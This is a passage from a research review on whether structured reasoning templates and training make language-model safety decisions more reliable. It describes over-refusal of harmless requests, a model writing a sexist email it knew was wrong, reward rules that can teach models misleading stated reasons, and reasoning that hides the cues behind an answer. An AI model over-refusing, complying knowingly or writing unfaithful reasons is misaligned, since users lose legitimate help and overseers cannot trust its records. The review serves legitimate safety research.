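| Nemotron 51B | 7.3 | 6.75 | 7.7 | 9.15 | 8.75 | 8.55 |

The procedure scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one, with an average gain of about 5%. The individual differences are small, though. Claude's gain of 0.35 on reasoning amounts to 7 points over all 20 questions, and a single answer improving from 3 to 10 would be enough to produce it. GPT-4o judged all the models' answers, including its own, and the researchers sometimes prompted it again when it marked an answer down for length or misread the reference answer.

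Extra computation could explain part of the gain. Castagna and colleagues themselves present the method as a way to give models more time to think. To isolate the effect of the critical questions, they ran two of the models with only the first and last steps, so that each made a plan and followed it unchecked. Llama's reasoning score rose from 8.05 to 8.3 with the plan alone and to 8.4 with the questions, so most of its gain came from planning. Nemotron's rose from 6.75 to 6.85 and then to 7.3, so most of its gain came with the questions. But the full procedure can make up to ten plans, while the shortened one makes only one. The researchers did not run a fairer test, which would give the model the same amount of computation without the questions, for instance by having it write several answers and return the most common one. They did notice that the procedure made a correct answer more likely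 when it was already among the replies the model might give, but never seemed to produce an entirely new one, and simply trying several times could have the same effect.

The pass mark also departs from argumentation theory, in which one badly answered critical question can defeat an argument. For example, an assistant might plan to tell the son how much sleeping medicine to hide in his mother's tea, on the premise that her doctor has approved it. The premises are clear and the conclusion follows from them, but nothing in the conversation mentions a doctor. The plan therefore fails the question about evidence but still passes overall, with seven positive answers out of eight.

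### Can models think of good questions themselves?

Fixed lists leave gaps, so a template also needs an open field where the model has to come up with other worthwhile objections. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, measured how well models do this. They collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions, and had journalists and fact-checkers label 4,976 questions about them. A question was useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it could not. Two annotators agreed moderately on these labels (kappa = 0.54).

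Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions about 57% of the time and the worst about 42%, averaged over three automatic scoring methods. The true rates are probably a little higher, because the scoring counted a question as useless if it matched none of the labelled ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

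The models' habit of repeating the same kinds of question may last longer than their scores. Half the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two patterns, one of which asks what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude relied on a similar pattern but applied it to better-chosen claims. A reviewer learns something about the argument from one such question, but would start to skip it after seeing "What evidence supports this?" in the objection field of a thousand records.

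In their earlier comparison with Walton's catalogue, Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that models neglected the reliability of sources as well as exceptions. Questions about sources made up 11% of the catalogue's questions but only 3% of the models' valid ones. Both omissions matter for safety judgments, because an assistant needs to consider whether it can rely on a user's claim to be a nurse, and a doctor's approval of hidden medicine is an exception. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt reduced the share of relevant questions from 81% to 71% for Llama 2 and from 68% to 29% for Zephyr, which began to generate questions that would fit any argument.

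Results from a 2025 shared task on generating critical questions suggest that argumentation schemes help when only some of the prompts include them. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases et al., 2025) describes the winning system, which scored 67.6 out of 100 after the organisers labelled its questions by hand. One model proposes questions and a second picks the best three. In development tests with small open models, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful when the prompts left out the schemes, and 56.5% when they included them. Pooling questions from both kinds of prompt raised this to 62.4%. Using a separate prompt for each scheme gave the lowest result, 51.6%.

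Choosing among the questions was harder than writing them. Favero and colleagues found that picking three of eight candidates at random gave 55.9% useful questions, compared with 59.3% when the second model chose and 93.5% for a perfect selector. So the small models usually wrote enough good questions, but selection was only slightly better than chance. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same difficulty when they asked models to label questions directly. The models' agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. A template with a single objection field depends on this weak step because the model must choose which objection deserves an answer.

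### Solvers and internal critics

Another approach hands part of the reasoning to a formal system. In *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had a compressed version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, write three short answers to each question, each with three supporting arguments. The model then listed which arguments conflicted. A program called a solver accepted only arguments that could be defended against every attack. The researchers first tried a cautious setting, which accepts neither of two arguments that attack each other if nothing else settles the conflict. Finally, the model answered the question with the accepted arguments added to its prompt.

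The model's average score over the eight MT-Bench categories rose from 5.96 to 6.09. Reasoning improved from 4.05 to 4.25, maths stayed at 2.80, and writing and role-play got slightly worse. These results provide only weak support and come from one small model. The solver calculates correctly, but it uses only the arguments and conflicts that the model supplies, so it can't account for an objection that the model leaves out.

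In work closer to safety, *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues tested an internal critic on six models. Within a single response, the model drafts a reply as a helpful assistant, switches to the role of critic, and then writes the final reply. The critic's instructions draw on legal, ethical or psychological theory. The legal critic, for example, considers precedent and standards of evidence. A control version has the same stages but instructs the critic only to reflect, so extra thinking is a less likely explanation for any gains than it is for Critical-Questions-of-Thought.

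Compared with simple reflection, the theory-guided critics cut the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, by 15 to 25 percentage points. They improved truthfulness by about 6% but worsened results on a test of bias by about the same amount. The critics made the models too sceptical, so they abandoned conclusions that the context supported and gave neutral answers instead. A model might answer that it can't tell which of two people made a mistake when the passage states who did. The same scepticism could make an assistant refuse harmless requests. A lower attack success rate doesn't prove better judgment, since a model that refused everything would score zero.

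### Training models to reconstruct arguments

Researchers can also train a model to reconstruct arguments, rather than prompting it with questions. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*. It turns a passage into a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises the writer left unstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reconstruction and translates it into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The model then judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If a check fails, the system tries again. The researchers produced 3,175 reconstructions, and about 41% of the premises in them were unstated in the original passages.

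The logical check is weaker than it sounds. Everyday arguments are rarely strictly valid, so the system adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" to make them valid. This premise serves as Toulmin's warrant, and it is usually the one in doubt. A safety record could pass the same check by adding "if the user mentions sleeping medicine, the assistant should refuse." The solver would confirm that the refusal follows, but a reviewer would still have to object to the rule.

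Training on the reconstructions still helped. Ryu and colleagues trained small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first on reconstructions and then on seven tasks that involve judging arguments. They trained other copies on free-form analyses of about the same length before the same tasks. The copies trained on reconstructions did better on all seven tasks at both sizes. On a legal reasoning task, the larger model scored 62.9 after reconstructions, 56.4 after free-form analyses and 54.7 with neither. Free-form analyses lowered its scores on the other six tasks.

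This is some of the best evidence that structure itself can help. But a different model wrote the free-form analyses, and they didn't go through the same checks, so their quality may explain part of the difference. The benefit was also less consistent when instruction-tuned models were trained to reconstruct arguments and then tested without further training. They got worse in 3 of 14 comparisons, including legal reasoning for one model. Adding fallacious arguments to the training data reduced the benefit, probably because the test tasks contained few fallacies. A model that assesses dubious requests would see more of them. The experiment changed how models were trained, so it doesn't show that writing out a structured argument improves the decision a model makes with it.

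### Does the format itself reduce accuracy?

Templates usually also have to be readable by software, so they are often written in JSON, a text format in which every entry has a named field. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned significantly worse under such restrictions than when they answered freely. In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, disputed the tests. Others have since summarised his objection as a claim that the tests compared the two conditions unfairly.

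Part of the disagreement comes from confusing asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through constrained decoding. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the format.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately, testing six open models and four commercial ones on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. For the open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered it by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92% but didn't make them more accurate. Three of the newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and some did better on logic puzzles with one.

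Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, also traced the losses mainly to differences in prompts and formats, after tests on eleven open models. They give a proof for the case where the request x and the reasoning R stay the same and only the answer is constrained. Let Y* be the correct answer, n tokens long, and let Zᵢ be the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens at step i on the way to Y*. Then the probability of the correct answer under the constraint is

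P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Zᵢ is at most 1, so the probability can't fall. Suppose a one-token verdict is "refuse" with probability 0.5, "answer" with probability 0.3, and unreadable text otherwise. Blocking the unreadable text raises "refuse" to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. But the proof assumes the format permits the correct answer. If the assistant should warn the user and the verdict field accepts only "answer" or "refuse", the probability of the right verdict is zero. The proof also doesn't cover formats that change the reasoning, for which Nguyen and colleagues found mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

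Newer evidence, however, shows that enforcing a fixed format can make some models less accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on one model and 25.3 on another, Llama 3.1 8B. A developer should therefore test enforcement on the model in question before assuming it is harmless.

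The study most relevant to templates is Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, because its format has several content fields. The model had to state its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach, the steps with verification, and the answer. Fan also asked for the same things in ordinary prose, which separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the format. These are the results on hard maths problems:

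| Model | Free reasoning | Same questions, in prose | Same questions, in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The strongest model was unaffected. The other two lost about 8 points from the questions alone and far more from the format. Haiku lost points largely because it ran out of its allotted length before finishing, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the length limit. On easy maths problems, JSON lowered no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan concludes that a format hurts performance when the task is already close to the limit of what a model can do. Strong models can reach that limit too, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems.

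Haiku 4.5 was also one of the models whose performance did not drop in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Their format had only two fields, reasoning and answer, and their maths problems were easier on average, which may explain the difference. A safety template with facts, harms, objections and replies looks more like Fan's format.

Fields can also help by making a model do work it would otherwise skip. In tests by Lee and colleagues, one open model guessed the answers to 16% of the logic puzzles without showing any reasoning when it answered freely, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Karov and colleagues (2025) report gains from attentive reasoning queries, which are targeted questions that a model answers before replying. But a model can fill in a required field without doing the work. GPT-5.4-nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points when software enforced an XML format, because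 the model filled the answer field with remarks such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation.

The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason freely and fill in the format afterwards. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss in Fan's experiment and most of the open models' losses in *The Format Tax*. But if the model has already settled on a verdict in its free reasoning, the completed template is an explanation written after the fact. To audit the judgment, a reviewer would have to read the free reasoning as well, so the developer would have to keep it.

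### What carries over to safety judgments

Fixed formats probably reduce accuracy on safety judgments too, since the losses don't seem specific to maths. On graduate-level questions in law, physics and philosophy, Fan found that GPT-4o scored 11 points lower with JSON and GPT-4o-mini 19 points lower, while the two Claude models did slightly better with it. The loss from a safety template would depend on how hard the judgments are for the model, which a maths score doesn't measure.

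The benefits of critical questions are less certain to carry over to safety judgments, because most hard safety cases have no agreed correct answer. A researcher can look up whether a model was right to change the answer to a sum from 32 to 30, but two careful reviewers may disagree about whether it should have refused a request about how to pick a lock after reconsidering it. Researchers therefore can't tell whether critical questions improve safety judgments just by counting how often they change them.

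Safety judgments also often depend on facts the model doesn't have. Critical-Questions-of-Thought can have the model redo its plan up to ten times, but replanning can't reveal whether the mother's doctor approved the hidden medicine. The sensible response is to ask the son, but the procedure has no step for doing so.

Developers can still test the template on cases with clear answers, such as requests that almost everyone would refuse and harmless requests that resemble them. Fan's design would suit this test, with the same model answering each request freely, then with the template's questions in prose, and then in the fixed fields, under the same length limit each time. Comparing the first two results would show the effect of the questions, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the format. The test should count harmful answers and over-refusals separately, because questions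 that merely made the model more cautious would reduce harmful answers but increase over-refusals.

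## Does training on a template make safety decisions more reliable?

Developers can also train a model on examples of reasoning that follows a template, so that it uses the template without instructions in the prompt. Almost any safety training makes a model refuse more, so a fair test compares template training with other safety training, including training to reason about safety without a fixed format.

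### Free-form reasoning over written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about safety. Melody Guan and colleagues started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They gave it requests and the text of the relevant safety policy, then collected its chains of thought and replies. A second model, which also had the policy, scored these, and the researchers discarded the poor ones. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the first model on the remaining examples, which taught it to recall the rules. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that score well. The scoring model helped supply the scores, so nobody had to label replies by hand.

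In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't trace him, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the question, identifies the trick, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. No template prescribed these steps or required the model to consider an innocent reading.

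OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. Safety training often improves one of these at the expense of the other, so improving both was a good result. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about the policy.

Later studies found limits. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models on examples written by seven reasoning models. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe habits from before the training. When one of them gave an unsafe reply, the researchers sampled eight replies to the same request, and in many cases more than half were safe. Whether such a model refuses therefore depends partly on chance,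 and a reviewer who reads one record sees only one of the decisions the model might have made. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that recent frontier models still fell short when they had to follow safety rules and other rules of behaviour together.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested which parts of the training matter, using a small model (1.5 billion parameters). Free-form reasoning with reinforcement learning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came next, ahead of supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of reasoning. The supervised training result matters for templates because the simplest way to teach one is to have the model imitate examples.

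### AltTrain

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites findings that some reasoning models refuse harmful requests less often than the models they were built from. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning models comply with so many harmful requests. It reports that the models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly when asked, but still helped with the harmful ones. The paper attributes this to training examples from maths and coding, which restate a problem and then solve it without a step for considering whether to do so.

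When In and colleagues used prompting alone to make models check whether a request was harmful before responding, the models still complied with many harmful requests. Asked for a sexist email about a colleague, one model correctly said that this would be unethical and illegal, but still wrote the email because the user had requested it.

The researchers therefore built AltTrain, a set of about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests with reasoning that always follows the same three steps:

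1. The model restates the request in one sentence.
2. It judges whether the request is harmful and gives a one-sentence reason.
3. If the request is harmful, the model writes that no further consideration is necessary and refuses. Otherwise it reasons at whatever length it needs and answers.

For the son who wants to hide sleeping medicine in his mother's tea, the model might write: "The user wants to know how much medicine his mother won't taste. I think this instruction is harmful because she has not agreed to take it. Therefore, no further consideration is necessary for this instruction." The record includes no objection about dementia patients, so a reviewer can see which harm the model identified but not whether it considered an exception.

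The table shows results for two small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Harmful compliance is the average attack success rate over six sets of harmful requests. In and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as ones containing the word "kill". Reasoning is the average score on maths and coding tests. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples of free-form reasoning modelled on deliberative alignment. All figures are percentages.

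| Training | R1-8B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning | R1-7B: harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 0.4 | 58.1 | 82.2 | 0 | 72.6 |
| Bare refusals | 10.6 | 18.8 | 54.1 | 6.8 | 29.2 | 55.8 |
| STAR-1 (free-form) | 17.6 | 21.2 | 56.0 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 71.2 |
| AltTrain (template) | 4.8 | 14.0 | 59.8 | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 |

On R1-8B, the template did best on every measure except over-refusal, which was lower in the untrained model. But this was the template's most favourable case. In and colleagues tested five sizes of R1, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the template led to less harmful compliance than STAR-1 at all of them. At every size except 8 billion, this gain in safety came with more over-refusal and slightly lower reasoning scores than STAR-1. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained on the template refused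 20.8% of the harmless requests, twice as many as the model trained on STAR-1.

R1-8B with the template also did worse on one of the six sets than its average suggests. It complied with 21.2% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a set of automatically generated jailbreak prompts, but with at most 5% in each of the other five sets.

### Which parts of the template matter?

In and colleagues also trained models on versions of the template with one step missing. Without the harm assessment, harmful compliance rose from 4.8% to 15.6% on R1-8B and from 14.3% to 31.5% on R1-7B. So training a model to write an assessment changes its behaviour, but this doesn't show that the reason it writes in a given case determines its decision in that case.

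Removing the restatement of the request made both models safer, with harmful compliance below 2%. R1-8B lost 3.5 points of reasoning ability, but R1-7B did better without the restatement on all three measures. The R1-7B results don't support the conclusion by In and colleagues that every step is essential.

The template fares worst against bare refusals, where the training examples replace the reasoning with a statement such as "I should not answer this question". On R1-7B, bare refusals cut harmful compliance to 6.8%, less than half the template's rate, with slightly less over-refusal. But they also weakened the model's other abilities, especially coding, where its score fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. A developer who needs a model that can still program would choose the template for that reason, not because it makes safer decisions.

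Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, had much worse results with bare refusals. They trained four models on different kinds of reasoning, including a template that checks each request against eight categories of harm, such as self-harm and privacy, and marks each one yes or no. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Reasoning in the training examples | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
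|---|---|---|
| Long, with instructions to avoid known faults | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Short, free-form | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Template with eight categories | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| None (bare refusals) | 31.5% | 4.8% |

The researchers used only 50 harmful questions, each in three versions, so the small differences between the three kinds of reasoning don't justify ranking them. Training on bare refusals did clearly worse on three of the four models. It left R1-7B complying with 63% of attacks, the same as before training, while In and colleagues reduced the same model's compliance to 6.8%. This may be because Zhang and colleagues left the reasoning section of their bare refusals empty, whereas In and colleagues included a sentence about not answering. The two studies also used different data and attacks. If the sentence made the difference, a model needs to write something before it refuses, but perhaps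 not much.

Zhang and colleagues also found a reason to keep the reasoning short. In some long examples, the model rejects the harmful request itself but hesitates over the story around it, such as whether to play a character the user has invented. Training on these examples taught models to comply in part. After examples with other faults had been removed, removing these as well cut the attack success rate on R1-7B from 45% to 21%. A model that has learned to stop after the harm assessment has less opportunity to reason its way into helping, but also to notice that its assessment was wrong.

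*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) puts the safety decision before the reasoning. It reports that this made R1-7B more resistant to attacks than several rival methods did. However, reasons that come after the decision can't influence it, so the record is less useful to a reviewer.

### The mix of examples

The share of harmless requests in the training data affected R1-8B far more than any step of the template did. In and colleagues varied the number of harmless examples in their 1,000-example set and kept the template the same:

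| Harmless examples | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 73.8% | 0.8% |

The model refused most harmless requests when its training data included no harmless examples, but with 500 it complied with harmful requests almost as often as it had before training. Knowing that a developer trained a model on a template is therefore little help in judging how cautious the model is.

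Adding training examples helped more than changing their mix. When In and colleagues expanded the training set from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, over-refusal fell to 2.4% on both R1-7B and R1-8B, while harmful compliance fell to 10.4% on R1-7B and stayed at 4.7% on R1-8B. This is the best evidence for AltTrain, because a model that had only become more or less cautious would have improved on one measure and worsened on the other. They think a wider variety of examples taught the models to assess harm more accurately. But they compared AltTrain with bare refusals and STAR-1 using 1,000 examples, and those methods might also improve with three times as many.

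Harmless examples also matter when training doesn't use a template. When Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning on harmful requests alone, the model's replies became very short and it began refusing harmless requests. The model could earn a high score by refusing everything, without reasoning about each case.

### AuditPlan and its reward rule

AltTrain's models learn by imitation, and nothing in their training penalises a bad harm assessment that happens to precede a good decision. AuditPlan, the system by Jampani and colleagues in which a model writes a short plan before each reply, adds such a penalty. After training the model on example plans, Jampani and colleagues use reinforcement learning with four automatic checks:

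- The plan has the required format.
- Its threat label (benign, jailbreak or leakage) matches the correct label for the prompt.
- Its action (answer, refuse or deflect) suits that kind of prompt.
- The reply carries out the planned action.

An obvious way to use these checks is to score the plan and the reply separately and add up the scores. A model can then earn most of the reward by refusing whenever it is unsure, even with the wrong label. Jampani and colleagues instead make the main part of the reward depend on the plan and the reply together, in a rule they call FaithGate. Suppose the model produces four different outputs for the son's question about his mother's tea, which counts as a jailbreak under AuditPlan's labels:

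| Plan | Reply | Reward from the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, refuse | Refuses | +2.0 |
| Leakage, refuse | Refuses | −0.5 |
| Jailbreak, refuse | Says it can't help, then states a dose | −2.0 |
| Benign, answer | States a dose | 0 |

A plan with a broken format also gets 0, whatever the reply. The gate gives the correct refusal by far the highest reward and penalises refusing with the wrong label. The heaviest penalty is for recognising the threat and helping anyway, as the model that wrote the sexist email did.

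The last row is a problem. A model that states the dose and labels the request benign gets a higher reward than one that refuses under the wrong label. The training method compares each output with the others for the same prompt. If R is an output's reward, μ the group's mean and σ its standard deviation, the output's advantage is roughly

A = (R − μ) / σ

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. For the four outputs above, μ is −0.125 and σ is about 1.43, so their advantages are +1.49, −0.26, −1.31 and +0.09. The gate alone would thus slightly encourage the model to give the dose under a false label.

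The full reward also includes separate scores for safety, leakage, plan quality, helpfulness and format. The mislabelled refusal ranks above the mislabelled dose only if these scores give it an advantage of more than 0.5 points. Jampani and colleagues intend every safe reply to rank above every unsafe one, and the low attack success rate after training suggests that the extra scores mostly achieve this. An auditor should still be concerned about the two outputs that state a dose, because the gate gives the one with the false label 2 points more than the other. Rewarding a model for its written reasons can in this way teach it to write misleading ones.

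### Did the plan or the reward make the difference?

Jampani and colleagues compared several ways of training the same 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used 300 harmful prompts to test attacks and 300 harmless ones to test over-refusal.

| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Imitating example plans and replies | 26.7% | 10.0% |
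| Reinforcement learning, reply only | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form reasons | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, plan with added-up scores | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, plan with FaithGate | 11.6% | 2.0% |

FaithGate was the best of the trained versions on both measures. Training on the structured plan without the gate did worse than training on free-form reasons on both, and let through more attacks than training on the reply alone. So the gain came from making the reward depend on a correct plan, not from the fixed form by itself. The form may still have been necessary, since software can check a threat label much more easily than a paragraph. Jampani and colleagues did not test a version that gated the reward on free-form reasons, perhaps with another model to judge them, which would help to settle this.

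The reported result for the FaithGate version is an average of three training runs, across which the attack success rate varied by only about 1.6 points. Five of six settings of the gate's values gave attack success rates between 11.6% and 12.9%. The mildest setting, with +1.0 for a correct refusal and −1.0 for an unsafe reply after a correct plan, gave 24.6%, no better than adding up the scores. In single runs, models with 4 and 7 billion parameters did slightly better than the 3-billion-parameter model.

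AuditPlan's 2% over-refusal rate can't be compared directly with AltTrain's 14%. Jampani and colleagues tested AuditPlan on harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests, while AltTrain's figure comes from XSTest, which uses harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. The untrained Qwen model already refused 1% of the UltraChat prompts.

### Reading AuditPlan's records as an auditor

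The plans are much less reliable than the decisions. With FaithGate, about 17% of the 3-billion-parameter model's plans fail the format check, 28% have the wrong threat label and 20% don't match the reply. Since one plan can have several faults, between 28% and 65% of the plans have at least one.

The test set had 900 prompts, including 300 that tried to extract hidden instructions. The reported rates imply about 42 bad replies: 35 to harmful prompts, one leak of hidden instructions, and 6 refusals of harmless requests. About 250 records had a wrong label. Even if every bad reply came with a wrong label, more than 200 of the mislabeled records would still have an acceptable reply. An auditor who investigated every wrong label would therefore find an acceptable reply in at least about five out of six cases.

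The auditor would also have trouble finding the wrong labels. Jampani and colleagues could count them because they knew the right label for every test prompt. In real use nobody has labelled the prompts, so software can check only the format and whether the reply matches the plan. If the model labels a homework question a jailbreak, plans to refuse and then refuses, the record passes both checks.

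A smaller model in the same study wrote better records than the larger one but made worse decisions, so a developer who chose between them by their records would pick the less safe model. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote 97.5% of its plans in the right format and chose the right threat label 92% of the time, but it complied with 27% of attacks and refused 11% of harmless requests.

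Jampani and colleagues suggest an optional safeguard for deployed models, in which software would replace the model's reply with a standard refusal whenever the plan was unreadable or the model planned to refuse and then complied. This would stop some harmful replies. But if unreadable plans were as common for harmless requests as for the whole test set, about one in six harmless requests would be refused because of a formatting error. The developer would need to fix the formatting first, or have the model try again.

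### Longer conversations and hidden purposes

Most of these experiments used small open models and single requests. Jampani and colleagues explicitly leave out longer conversations and attacks that arrive through tools or retrieved documents, which matter a great deal for agents. A small test by In and colleagues did cover conversations that start innocently and gradually become harmful. Across ten tasks and four model sizes, AltTrain's models complied in 6 of 40 cases, compared with 9 for STAR-1 and 21 for untrained models. The difference between AltTrain and STAR-1 is too small to mean much, and at the two smaller sizes STAR-1's models never complied while AltTrain's did three times. The tasks also varied widely in seriousness, from a recipe for methamphetamine to a profane rant about inflation.

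Typical mistakes by In and colleagues' models included missing a harmful purpose behind a phrase such as "for educational purposes" and refusing some harmless requests that contained the word "kill". The models' harm assessment evidently still depends partly on surface wording, the weakness XSTest was designed to expose.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fifteen models would refuse harmful aims that they had to infer from scattered pieces of context. The models almost always refused these aims when they were stated outright, but far less often when they had to be inferred. Failure to understand doesn't seem to explain this, since the models that Fu and colleagues checked could usually infer harmless aims of the same kind. Two safety-trained versions of R1-7B, including one trained on STAR-1, refused every explicit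 harmful request but complied with many of the inferred ones. Both also refused more than a third of harmless requests on XSTest.

Fu and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in both AltTrain and AuditPlan, although they tested neither. AltTrain's examples restate the request in one sentence, which may be too little for a model to gather clues from a long document. AuditPlan has no field for the user's purpose. Fu and colleagues also found that models refused more of the inferred requests when they reasoned for longer, whereas AltTrain's models use an average of only 69 tokens per safety query. A template for agents would probably need a field that requires the model to state what the whole task would accomplish before it assesses the harm.

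### The case for judgment over fixed forms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for training models to use judgment instead of fixed procedures. In training, it uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long document that explains how the company wants Claude to behave and why. This document replaced a list of separate principles. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that a model must understand the reasons behind its instructions to cope with situations nobody foresaw, and that broad principles carry over to new cases better than specific rules applied mechanically.

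This is a serious objection to AltTrain, whose template requires the model to refuse harmful requests immediately. When the user asks for the elevator in a burning building, the template allows only a refusal or plain directions, not a warning. The son with the sleeping medicine should get a suggestion to call his mother's doctor, but the model can't easily offer one after writing that no further consideration is necessary. AuditPlan's third action, deflect, allows such replies, but the plan doesn't record what the model will offer or why.

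The objection is weaker against templates that fix only the questions. If a template requires the strongest argument against a verdict, the model still has to decide how much weight to give that argument. This may lead it to use judgment where it would otherwise have followed a habit. Deliberative alignment differs because OpenAI fixes the policy and leaves the form of the reasoning open.

Some of the experiments support Anthropic's view. The free-form model trained by Kim and colleagues varied the length of its reasoning with the request, using about 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it might not be qualified to give. A template with the same few short questions every time makes this harder. But Zhang and colleagues' finding about hesitation is evidence against letting a model reason freely, at least for small models facing deliberate attacks. None of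 these studies compares a template with training on a document like Anthropic's, so the dispute rests mostly on argument.

Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage of the constitution quoted in *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, that clear rules offer more of the transparency and predictability an auditor needs. If the policy forbids stating a dose for hidden medicine, a reviewer can see at once whether a reply broke it. If the policy asks for good judgment, two assistants might treat the son differently, and a reviewer might find both records reasonable. The law professor Yuval Shany is more optimistic in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He says the constitution often states broad principles, but its definitions, worked examples and ranked priorities still give people concrete tools for interpreting Claude's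 decisions.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper, gives his personal view in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026). He believes models need laws just as people do, especially as they become smarter, and he would rather tell them which values and rules to follow than ask them to make their own choices. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic also spends dozens of pages on rules and values, and that the real disagreement is about uncertain cases.

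Anthropic uses both fixed rules and case-by-case judgment. Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the constitution keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. A fixed rule makes sense there because a single wrong answer could be catastrophic, while refusing a few legitimate researchers does much less harm. For everyday questions about medicines or cleaning products, the best reply often depends on a detail that no list of rules would cover.

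## Does the written argument determine the decision?

The experiments with AltTrain and AuditPlan did not show whether the reason a model writes in a given case determines its verdict. To test this, researchers either introduce an influence on the decision and check whether the model mentions it, or change the written reasons and check whether the decision changes.

### Early tests on free-form reasoning

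In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its answer. The researchers gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one example, the written steps clearly affected the answer. The question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers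 changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it went on to calculate 6% and chose the closest wrong option, 4.67%.

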